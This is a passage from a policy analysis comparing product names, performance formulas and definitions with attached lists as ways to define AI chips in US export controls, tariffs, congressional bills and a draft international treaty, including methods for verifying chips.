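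The best argument for naming chips is probably that it lets regulators control a chip the formula underrates, such as the H20. The American letter that stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 in April 2025 also covered chips that matched its memory or link speeds. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Officials had stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again without changing a threshold.

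However, none of the American measures described below relies on names alone. Officials used names to warn buyers, announce a decision and explain a rule, but a formula determined what the law covered.

### A warning about three Huawei chips

General Prohibition 10 of the American export rules forbids anyone to buy, use, store, move or service goods that they know are connected to a violation of those rules. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, published on 13 May 2025, BIS warned that the prohibition probably applied to advanced Chinese AI chips and named three of them, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

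BIS reasoned that the designer of such a chip probably uses American software, or the factory uses equipment that depends on American technology, or both. Sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chip back to the designer would then each have needed an American licence. Without those licences, a company that knowingly used the chip risked a fine and its staff risked prison, even outside the United States.

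Naming the chips matters here because the prohibition depends on what the buyer knows. Before the guidance, a data-centre operator could plausibly have said it did not know that an Ascend 910C was a legal problem, but that became much harder to say afterwards. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, reads the guidance as notice to companies everywhere that these chips were probably made in violation of American rules. A formula gives weaker notice, since the operator would first need reliable performance figures from Huawei to apply it.

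But BIS called the list of three names "illustrative" and promised to update it as needed. The warning covers every chip that meets the parameters in entry 3A090 and comes from a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If Huawei had started selling the 910C under a new name a week later, its customers would have faced the same risk, though they could have claimed slightly more plausibly that they didn't know the warning applied.

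BIS also misspelt one of the three names, as "Ascent 910D". The error is harmless because the names are only examples, and the parameters determine which chips are controlled. If the list itself had been the law, a defence lawyer could have used the error. BIS exempted people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do, which is how someone would find out whether an unlisted chip meets the parameters.

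### How BIS turned a product name into numbers

On 8 December 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to government-approved Chinese customers. The United States would receive 25 per cent, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Until then BIS had normally refused licences for such sales.

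People in the industry knew what an H200 was, but the announcement alone did not allow anyone to ship one. It left open how many chips Nvidia could sell and who would check them. Another law firm, Pillsbury, says the announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, although the words Cassidy Levy Kent quotes from Trump's post mention only Nvidia's chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its case-by-case licensing rule 38 days later, on 15 January 2026, with limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. In its summary, the bureau described the eligible chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips". The regulation itself defines them only by the numerical limits, and the product names appear only in the explanatory part of the document.

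The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, while AMD's MI325X is less than 1 per cent below the limit on TPP and about 8 per cent below the limit on memory bandwidth. The limits in what is commonly called the H200 rule therefore fit AMD's chip better.

The summary also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This would fix the set of eligible chips without listing them, and a chip launched in February 2026 could never qualify. However, the condition does not appear in the text that amends the regulations, so its legal force is doubtful.

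A different condition in the regulations has some of the same effect. A maker's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP. A company that had sold 400,000 of a chip in the United States could send up to 200,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not be exported there at all, because it would have no US shipments. A chip launched in the United States in 2027 could qualify under the regulations but not under the summary.

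To apply this cap, BIS has to know which sales are of the same product, much as the CFE parties had to know which tanks were versions of the M-60. It identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power use. A company cannot enlarge its allowance simply by giving two different chips the same name.

### A tariff that fits two chips

On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on what the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) calls "a very narrow category of semiconductors". The proclamation names no products, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

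The tariff applies to a chip, or a product containing one, if both its TPP and its memory bandwidth fall within one of two pairs of ranges. US Customs and Border Protection sets them out in CBP's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*:

| Range | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| First | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 |
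| Second | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 |

The customs broker Joffroy warns importers that these ranges are "closed bands, not thresholds", so a chip can be too powerful for the tariff to apply. The next table applies the ranges to five chips, using approximate figures published by their makers. The B200 is a newer and faster Nvidia chip, and the MI300X is the MI325X's predecessor.

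| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January licensing limits? | Within a tariff range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 | Yes | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No, too powerful |

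The memory range separates each of the two chips from a related chip with the same computing speed. A government that wanted to tax powerful chips in general would probably not have exempted the B200. A formula effectively names a product when its ranges are so narrow that only that product falls inside them, and these ranges are very nearly that narrow.

The ranges are so narrow that rounding can change whether a chip falls inside one. Introl gives the MI325X's speed as 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its TPP as 20,800. The second range starts just above 20,800, so on those figures AMD would not owe the 25 per cent duty. AMD's own figure is 1,307.4 trillion, about half a per cent higher, which gives a TPP of about 20,918 and puts the chip inside the range.

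The ranges may also miss a version of the H200. Nvidia sells a plug-in card, the H200 NVL, that runs somewhat slower than the standard model. Its published speed implies a TPP of about 13,400, which is below the first range. A tariff on "the Nvidia H200" would presumably have covered both versions.

The tariff makes most sense as a way to collect the 25 per cent that Trump had announced. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* cites a Reuters report that chips bound for China must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing. They count as imports when they arrive. Most American buyers are exempt, including large data centres, start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The White House also ruled out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. That leaves chips bound for China as the obvious source of revenue.

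Cassidy Levy Kent points out that the proclamation does not connect the tariff to the export policy, and that using the tariff law for this purpose would be new. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) treats the tariff as part of the deal with Nvidia, which seems right.

The White House did not explain why it used numbers when it had two products in mind. One advantage is that Nvidia cannot avoid the duty by renaming the chips. But it could avoid the duty on the H200 by slowing the chip's memory by just over 6 per cent, although it would have to explain the change to BIS when it applied for a licence. The narrow ranges also give up the main benefit of a formula, which is that it covers chips nobody has designed yet. For a duty on two known products, it would have been simpler to name them and add "or any version of them".

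### Chinese limits on the same chip

China also restricted the H200, through instructions to companies and import approvals for that particular chip. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies by May 2026 to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The companies had held off on buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

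Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House of Representatives committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

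Chinese officials relaxed their position slightly over the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training models. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models. Beijing distinguished between two uses of the same chip, which can't be done by product name or performance formula alone.

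James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approved the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

Two unnamed people told CNA that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval by November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the third quarter, all from the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost about $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, other companies may have shipped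 the chips, or the sources may have exaggerated.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, but it was under heavy scrutiny in Congress at the time. The American permission remained in place. Three days later BIS still cited the January rule as the basis of its policy, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The same article reports House committee figures showing that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

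The small number of chips that arrived is a poor measure of the January rule. BIS had approved hundreds of thousands, but first Beijing and then Nvidia kept most of them out.

### Successors, rivals and lobbying

A company can get around a list of names by releasing a new product that is not on it. If BIS had banned only "the Nvidia A100", Nvidia could have sold the A800 without slowing its links to other chips. A government could cover every version of a named chip, as the CFE Treaty's type rule did for tanks. But it would still have to decide whether each new chip was a version of an old one, and Nvidia launches chips far more often than armies adopt tanks.

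This objection applies to lists of forbidden products. When a government forbids everything above a threshold but permits one product by name, a successor stays forbidden until the government permits it too. The risk is that a maker will improve the chip and keep the name. The laboratory tests that BIS requires guard against this by tying the permission to what the chip can do.

A list also helps the makers it leaves out. The three chips in the Ascend guidance all come from Huawei, so if the rule had covered only those chips, a nervous buyer could have turned to Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. BIS avoided most of this problem by tying the warning to 3A090. When BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200, it set limits that AMD's chip also met.

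Sometimes a government wants chipmakers whose products are not on the list to gain sales. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Chinese regulators considering whether buyers of the H200 should have to show that they were also investing in chips from Huawei or Cambricon. Increased sales for Huawei would have been a reason for Beijing to restrict the H200.

Lobbying is a more serious worry. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, write that Trump's decision on the H200 followed "intense lobbying" by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* says the lobbying worked. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But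 The Straits Times reports that Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China and that Trump never agreed.

Companies can still influence a rule written as a formula. Someone had to choose the limit of 21,000, and AMD's chip falls just below it. Naming a product makes the beneficiary obvious, whereas few readers of the tariff ranges would have recognised the H200 without the fact sheet. But naming probably makes lobbying more attractive, because a company that gets its own product named can keep the whole benefit, while getting a general threshold raised also helps its competitors.

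Names are also awkward when a government wants to limit a total. In November 2026 BIS limited the computing power that data centres anywhere in the world can provide to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, 330 B200s or an equivalent mixture of the two. To set the same limit using product names, BIS would still have had to assign each product a number.

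## The case for a definition with a list attached

A government could use a definition to determine which chips a rule covers and publish a list of the models it has already found to meet that definition, as the CFE Treaty did for tanks. An exporter who found the H200 on the list would not have to calculate anything, and a new chip not yet on the list would still be covered if it met the definition.

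Parts of this arrangement already exist in American chip rules and bills and in a draft international agreement. Their definitions do not refer to the CFE Treaty, so the comparison with its Protocol is an analogy that their drafters did not propose.

### The H20 letter

When American officials stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 in April 2025, they built a definition around that one product. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 "and any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement applied to China, other countries under an American arms embargo, and companies with their headquarters or parent company in any of them.

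Nvidia could not have escaped this rule by renaming the H20 or slowing only its memory, because a chip with the H20's link speed still needed a licence. Nvidia therefore could not get around the rule as it had got around the 2022 formula with the A800. Fortune (2025) reports that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip and "their equivalents", so AMD did not gain from the change.

The wording Nvidia disclosed does not define "combination". A chip with 90% of the H20's memory speed and 90% of its link speed would match neither figure, and whether it matched the combination would depend on how officials combine the two.

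Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just outside the published thresholds, so it had little warning. The company first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Fortune. Nvidia (2025) later put the charge at $4.5 billion, for unsold stock and purchases it had already committed to. That was almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold that quarter. If BIS had been required to classify each new version of a listed chip before its first sale, Nvidia would probably have learned of the problem before it built up the stock.

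A government can also send such a letter privately to one company, but the parties to a treaty would have to see the new entry and be able to object to it.

### Notices to BIS before a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects much of the information it would need for a public list. Under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, companies must notify BIS before they sell weaker AI chips to China without a licence. Each notice must include the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and a data sheet or other document that shows how the maker designed and marketed it. These items match the tests in entry 3A090, including whether the chip is meant for data centres. The CFE data sheets had almost nothing comparable on a vehicle's purpose.

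However, the notice covers a particular sale and goes only to BIS. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS, answering exporters' questions, said it had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips. BIS might also require a licence for a chip that met all the technical conditions, because of the quantity or the buyer.

That is a good reason not to publish a list of chips that companies may freely sell, but a weaker reason not to publish a list of chips that BIS has classified. The CFE lists recorded only whether a model was a tank, and other parts of the treaty limited how many tanks a state could have. BIS could likewise publish a chip's classification and still refuse to let a particular buyer have 50,000 of the chips.

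Companies' notices to BIS would also leave gaps in the list. According to *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, a notice to exporters, BIS later split the exception in two. One still requires companies to notify BIS about sales to China, Macau and countries under an arms embargo, while the other lets them sell to certain destinations without advance notice.

### How bills in Congress define a covered chip

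Three recent American bills define AI chips by their export-control entry, their performance or both. None of the definitions includes product names.

The first, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The text on the Senate Banking Committee's website applies to advanced chips for data centres and takes its performance measures from entry 3A090. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

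The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 began its definition with chips classified under two export-control entries. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, adds entries and "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It also directs the Commerce Secretary to modify the definition "routinely" so that only data-centre products remain subject to the act.

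The act would also allow the Secretary to keep a record of covered chips abroad, with each one's location and current user. This inventory of individual chips would be closer to the CFE parties' annual reports on their holdings than to the Protocol's lists of types. An inventory is easier to check if everyone already agrees which models belong in it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten licensing for China. It has the most detailed definition, at least in the version that Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the same month. A chip comes under the act if BIS has classified it under 3A090 or a related entry, if it is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to such a chip, or if it reaches any of these thresholds:

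- TPP of 4,800
- TPP of 2,400 and performance density of 1.6
- TPP of 1,600 and performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, link speed of 1,100, or a sum of the two of 1,700

The last threshold covers the H20 because of the chip's fast memory, and it combines the two speeds by adding them.

Mast includes both the entries and the numbers, which makes the definition easier to widen than to narrow. If BIS added a chip to 3A090, the act would cover it automatically. The act would also still cover any chip that reached its own numbers, even if BIS raised the thresholds in 3A090. BIS could change the act's numbers only after a waiting period of more than two years, and it would first have to consult Congress and win a majority vote on a committee of several agencies.

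The phrase "substantially similar" makes the thresholds less definite. A chip with a TPP of 1,590 and a density of 3.2 misses the third threshold by less than 1 per cent, and an exporter cannot tell from the text whether that is close enough to count. A published list would at least record how officials decided earlier cases.

The act has a second, stricter class of "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every licence for China. A chip belongs to this class if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the first three thresholds in the list above apply instead, so two chips with identical specifications can end up in different classes:

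| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Class under the June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered, because of its memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered |
| A chip with the H200's figures, first marketed in 2027 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted |
| B200 | 36,000 | More than 21 | Restricted |

The CFE negotiators used a similar device when they counted wheeled tanks only if the tanks entered service after the treaty. But they also had a list of what was in service in 1990. Mast's definition has no such list, and no rule about when a modified chip becomes a new one. Nvidia could fit an H200 with a different cooler in 2027 and argue that it first marketed the chip in 2024. An official could reply that the product was new. A list of the models on sale on 1 January 2026, with a rule about their variants, would settle the dispute.

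By early November 2026 the Senate had put the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Acts needed agreed in early December to include them in the final bill, and that they had changed little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

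Eastland writes that the AI OVERWATCH Act would keep chips of the B200's class out of China for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. Mast's June text sets no end date for the ban but lets BIS revise the thresholds after a waiting period. Both descriptions could be right if negotiators shortened that period to 18 months.

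### The H100-equivalent

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft measures computing capacity against a named product. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 SXM, the version that sits on a server's circuit board. The draft fixes this at a TPP of 15,824, so the unit would stay the same even if Nvidia changed the H100. (The usual figure of 15,832 comes from rounding the chip's speed slightly differently.)

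To convert a collection of chips, one adds up their TPP and divides by 15,824. For 1,000 H20s:

1,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 150 H100-equivalents

A treaty that counted items, as the CFE Treaty did, would count 1,000 H20s the same as 1,000 B200s. Under a cap on items, an owner would get rid of H20s first and keep B200s, each of which has about 15 times the total processing performance (TPP). States reducing their tanks had a similar reason to scrap the oldest first, but performance probably varies much more among chips than among tanks.

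The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing capacity, measured by TPP, or memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H20 has 96, so 1,000 H20s are 1,200 H100-equivalents by memory, eight times the result by TPP. Fourteen H20s have enough memory to make a covered cluster, whereas it would take 107 to reach the threshold by computing capacity.

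The draft also gives examples of covered clusters. The table uses the makers' approximate figures to compare four of these clusters, and the 14 H20s, with the threshold of 16.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents by computing | H100-equivalents by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 24 | 24 |
| 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips | 30 | 13 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips | 182 | 167 |
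| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 303 | 614 |
| 14 H20s | 2 | 17 |

Four of the draft's examples meet the definition, so an inspector who recognised one could skip the arithmetic. The remaining example, "every supercomputer", conflicts with the definition, which covers only sets of AI chips. Japan's Fugaku is a supercomputer, but it runs on general-purpose processors without separate AI chips. The drafters would have to decide whether the example or the definition takes precedence, a question the CFE Treaty also left open.

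The "either" in the definition works well for deciding whether a cluster needs monitoring, but it would work less well for a national ceiling. A government with 1,000 H20s would want to use the measure under which they count as 150, and its rivals would want the one under which they count as 1,200. The parties would have to choose one measure or set a ceiling for each.

Someone also needs the power to revise the numbers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would agree limits on computation with its member states, which would then have legal force in each state. It could lower the limits if better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. This would make it much stronger than the CFE's Joint Consultative Group, where a single objection could block a change. The proposal limits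 how much computation an AI system uses, so the parties would still need a separate definition of the chips they inspect.

### A type rule based on the die

The nearest equivalent of the CFE type rule for chips would be to list a die and count every product that contains it.

The H100, H800, H200 and H20 all use the same die, which Nvidia calls the GH100. If the 2022 rule had listed that die, the H800 and the H20 would have needed a licence from their first day on sale. Nvidia can slow a chip's links or switch off part of its circuitry fairly quickly, but a new die takes many months of engineering and testing. A type rule would therefore block the quickest way to get around a formula.

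Listing dies would also cover products that regulators may not want to control. Nvidia uses the same die in the L40S, a card for data centres, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Listing that die would affect gamers unless the rule exempted their cards.

Chips are also harder to count than tanks, because a tank has one hull but a chip can have several dies. AMD's MI300X contains eight compute dies, and its MI300A has six of the same kind alongside ordinary processor dies. The rule could count each product as one item, or it could count the compute dies separately, as eight and six. The drafters would also have to define "the same die", since makers often revise a design slightly between production runs.

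### Exempt variants

A chip agreement could list exempt cut-down chips by name, as the CFE parties listed look-alikes, and count every other version. Nvidia would have to request an exemption for the H20 before selling it, and officials could look at its memory speed as well as its TPP. Regulators could then find the weakness in their formula before thousands of chips had left the country.

Whether an exemption is safe depends on how permanently the maker has limited the chip. If the maker destroyed the connections to part of the circuitry, a buyer would struggle to restore them. Software limits are easier to undo, much as a workshop could put the seats back in an MT-LB. In 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with software that slowed cryptocurrency mining, and within weeks the company accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction.

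The CFE rule for granting exemptions would work badly for chips. A new look-alike was exempt only if every party agreed, which made sense because the parties' command-post vehicles didn't compete for customers. In a chip treaty, China could block an exemption for an American chip to protect Huawei's sales, and the United States could block one for a Huawei chip to protect American sales. If BIS granted exemptions alone, it could decide quickly, but each request would give a company another chance to lobby.

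### Data sheets and test samples

A chipmaker could supply a data sheet for each listed die, as CFE parties did for each exemplar, and name every product that uses the die. The Bureau of Industry and Security already asks for most of the necessary figures in licence applications under its January 2026 rule. The sheet would also have to give the die's area, which the density threshold requires.

Photographs would be much less useful for chips than they were for tanks, because an H20 and an H100 can look almost the same and a heatsink normally covers the package.

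A laboratory can test a chip, as the January rule requires, more easily than an inspector could test a tank's armour. But TPP is a theoretical maximum, and chips normally run real programs more slowly. A laboratory that measured 85 per cent of the stated speed would have to find out whether the maker had overstated the figure or the test program had not used the whole chip. A treaty would therefore need a standard test and an agreed margin of error.

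### First sale or first installation

For chips, the equivalent of a tank's entry into service could be the maker's first sale of the product or its first installation in a data centre.

The first sale is easier to police, because a small number of companies design most of the world's AI chips. But Google has installed most of its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out their computing power, so it could deploy a new model on a large scale without ever selling it. The AI OVERWATCH definition has a similar gap, since its stricter thresholds for new chips apply to those "first marketed for sale" after 1 January 2026. A duty to announce a chip at its first sale or first installation, whichever came earlier, would cover both companies that sell their chips and companies that keep them.

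If the CFE exemption for prototypes were applied to chips, it would need a limit on quantity. A country could not fight a war with a few experimental tanks, but a company could train a model on several thousand chips that it described as test samples. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would be one possible limit.

The CFE Treaty also did not cover tanks outside Europe, because a tank in Texas posed no immediate threat to Hungary. An agreement on chips could not safely leave out installations outside its members' territory, because a developer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them the same day. The parties would have to persuade other governments to report new models, or require their own chipmakers to report where they had sent those models.

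## Where the three approaches part

A formula, a list of names, and a definition with a list attached would all cover a correctly labelled Nvidia H100. They can give different results for a relabelled or newly released chip, and they differ in who settles disputes.

### Whether an inspector can tell what a chip is

An inspector under the CFE Treaty could walk round a tank, look at the gun and compare the tank with a photograph. According to the State Department's analysis on FAS's site, Article XV also allowed governments to use satellites and aircraft for verification, and forbade concealment that interfered with it. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show which chips are inside. Even an inspector in the server room cannot tell how fast a chip computes by looking at it.

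An inspector has to know the product's name to apply a named list, its computing speed to apply a formula, and which die is in the package to apply a type rule based on dies. An inspector applying a formula would probably read the product name and look up the speed, so a false name could defeat a formula as easily as a list.

The cheapest way to check chips is by serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those the owner has reported to BIS. This works only if the records are good, and American rules do not generally require companies to log the chips they hold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry with a unique ID for every state-of-the-art chip, which would fill that gap. However, anyone could still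 fake a serial number by printing a new label.

American prosecutors have already brought cases of this kind. In December 2025 the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. The department also charged two other men and alleges that people working for one of them relabelled Nvidia processors. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of a scheme that included deceiving inspectors about the equipment at a site.

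Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming the result cryptographically. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, which stays the same if the chip is relabeled. A chip that is switched on can use its key to sign a random message from the inspector, and the maker's records can show which model received that key.

The owner, however, has the chip for years. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, who might extract the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the security problems of relying on features built into chips. Under a treaty, American inspectors checking a Huawei chip would probably depend on Huawei's own records of its keys, and Chinese inspectors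 would have the same difficulty with Nvidia.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. The maker would run the program on every chip before sale, using many starting numbers. An inspector would later pick one of those numbers, run the program again and compare the result with the maker's. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better match from two runs identified it every time.

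A single run would not be accurate enough for a large data centre. An error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean about 120 misidentified chips out of 10,000, and the rate would probably rise, because each chip would have 9,999 possible wrong matches instead of 23. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip. They also say researchers still have to establish whether fingerprints stay the same over a chip's life, after transport and at different temperatures. The method cannot identify an unregistered chip.

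A chip's model should be easier to recognise than the individual chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a measurement that distinguished an Nvidia RTX 5090, with 170 working processor blocks, from an RTX PRO 6000, with 188. The readings hardly changed under heavy load, and an ordinary cloud customer could take them without special permission. Both products use the same die with different parts switched off, so the measurement can separate products that a type rule would treat as one. But the experiment used only one chip of each model.

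Opening the package gives better evidence about the die. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Huawei Ascend 910Cs and concluded that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had made the dies. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. A laboratory can therefore match dies across products, as a type rule would require. But taking a chip apart usually destroys it, so inspectors could do this only to samples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could also test a few randomly selected chips at the factory against the intended design.

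Some tests leave the chip intact. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that engineers can find counterfeit and relabelled parts by X-raying them, or by comparing their leakage current and timing with the normal range. *FedEDAuth* (2026) describes similar comparisons with "golden samples", parts known to be genuine. Under a treaty, the samples would have to come from the chip's maker, or from a buyer the inspectors trusted.

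A benchmark measures computing speed directly, but a high score is much more informative than a low one. A chip that reaches a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,000 in a fair test can do at least that much, while one that reaches 2,000 may be slow or may have been limited in software by its owner. An inspector therefore cannot clear a chip on a low score without also knowing what the chip is. The first TPP figure comes from the exporter, because applicants for American export licences must state the total TPP of each item, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

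Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS collect samples by choosing serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already know how to swap chips out. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. They also warn against relying on inspections alone. Early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on known facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

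A blind trial would show which of these checks an agreement could rely on. A laboratory could take several hundred chips of a dozen models, put false labels on some, slow others with software, and count the mistakes inspectors make with each method. Tee and Happel tested 24 chips of the same model, and nobody was trying to fool the test.

### How quickly each rule goes out of date

The 1990 list of tanks included the T-34, which the Soviet army had introduced in 1940. Britain brought one new main battle tank into service between the treaty's signing and 2016, the Challenger 2. Nvidia introduced at least seven data-centre chips between May 2020 and the end of 2024: the A100, A800, H100, H800, H20, H200 and B200.

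If nobody updates a list of names, it still identifies the old products correctly, but they make up a shrinking share of what people buy. A formula that isn't updated tends to cover a growing share instead. The TPP threshold of 4,800 was just below the score of Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2020, and by late 2022 a gaming card, the RTX 4090, had passed it.

An earlier American formula for computers had the same problem. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2006), it counted operations on short numbers, which cheap microprocessors had begun to perform routinely for multimedia, so it could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific computing by up to a factor of two. A formula therefore covers more ordinary chips as it ages, whereas an aging list misses a growing number of powerful ones.

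The next table compares the approximate dates on which four chips became available with the first American measure that dealt with each.

| Chip | Available from | American measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | Letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | 27 months |
| Nvidia A800 | November 2022 | Removal of the link-speed test, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 | Letter to Nvidia, April 2025 | About 14 months |
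| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2023 | Guidance naming the chip, May 2025 | About two years |

The letter about the A100, which Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing, required a licence for exports to China about six weeks before BIS published its first AI chip formula. The United States had no earlier rule written for AI chips, so the 27 months don't really measure a delay in updating. The other three figures are more useful. The letter about the H20 and the guidance on the Ascend 910B took longer than the revision of the formula, even though officials should be able to name a product faster than they can rewrite a formula. Drafting probably took little of that time. Officials first had to find out what the product could do, decide that it mattered and accept the cost to trade.

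Officials can also name a chip before it is on sale. The May 2025 guidance included the Ascend 910D, which *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* (Tom's Hardware) called "upcoming". The guidance did not include the original Ascend 910, which Huawei had bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, so a buyer had to check the letter after the number.

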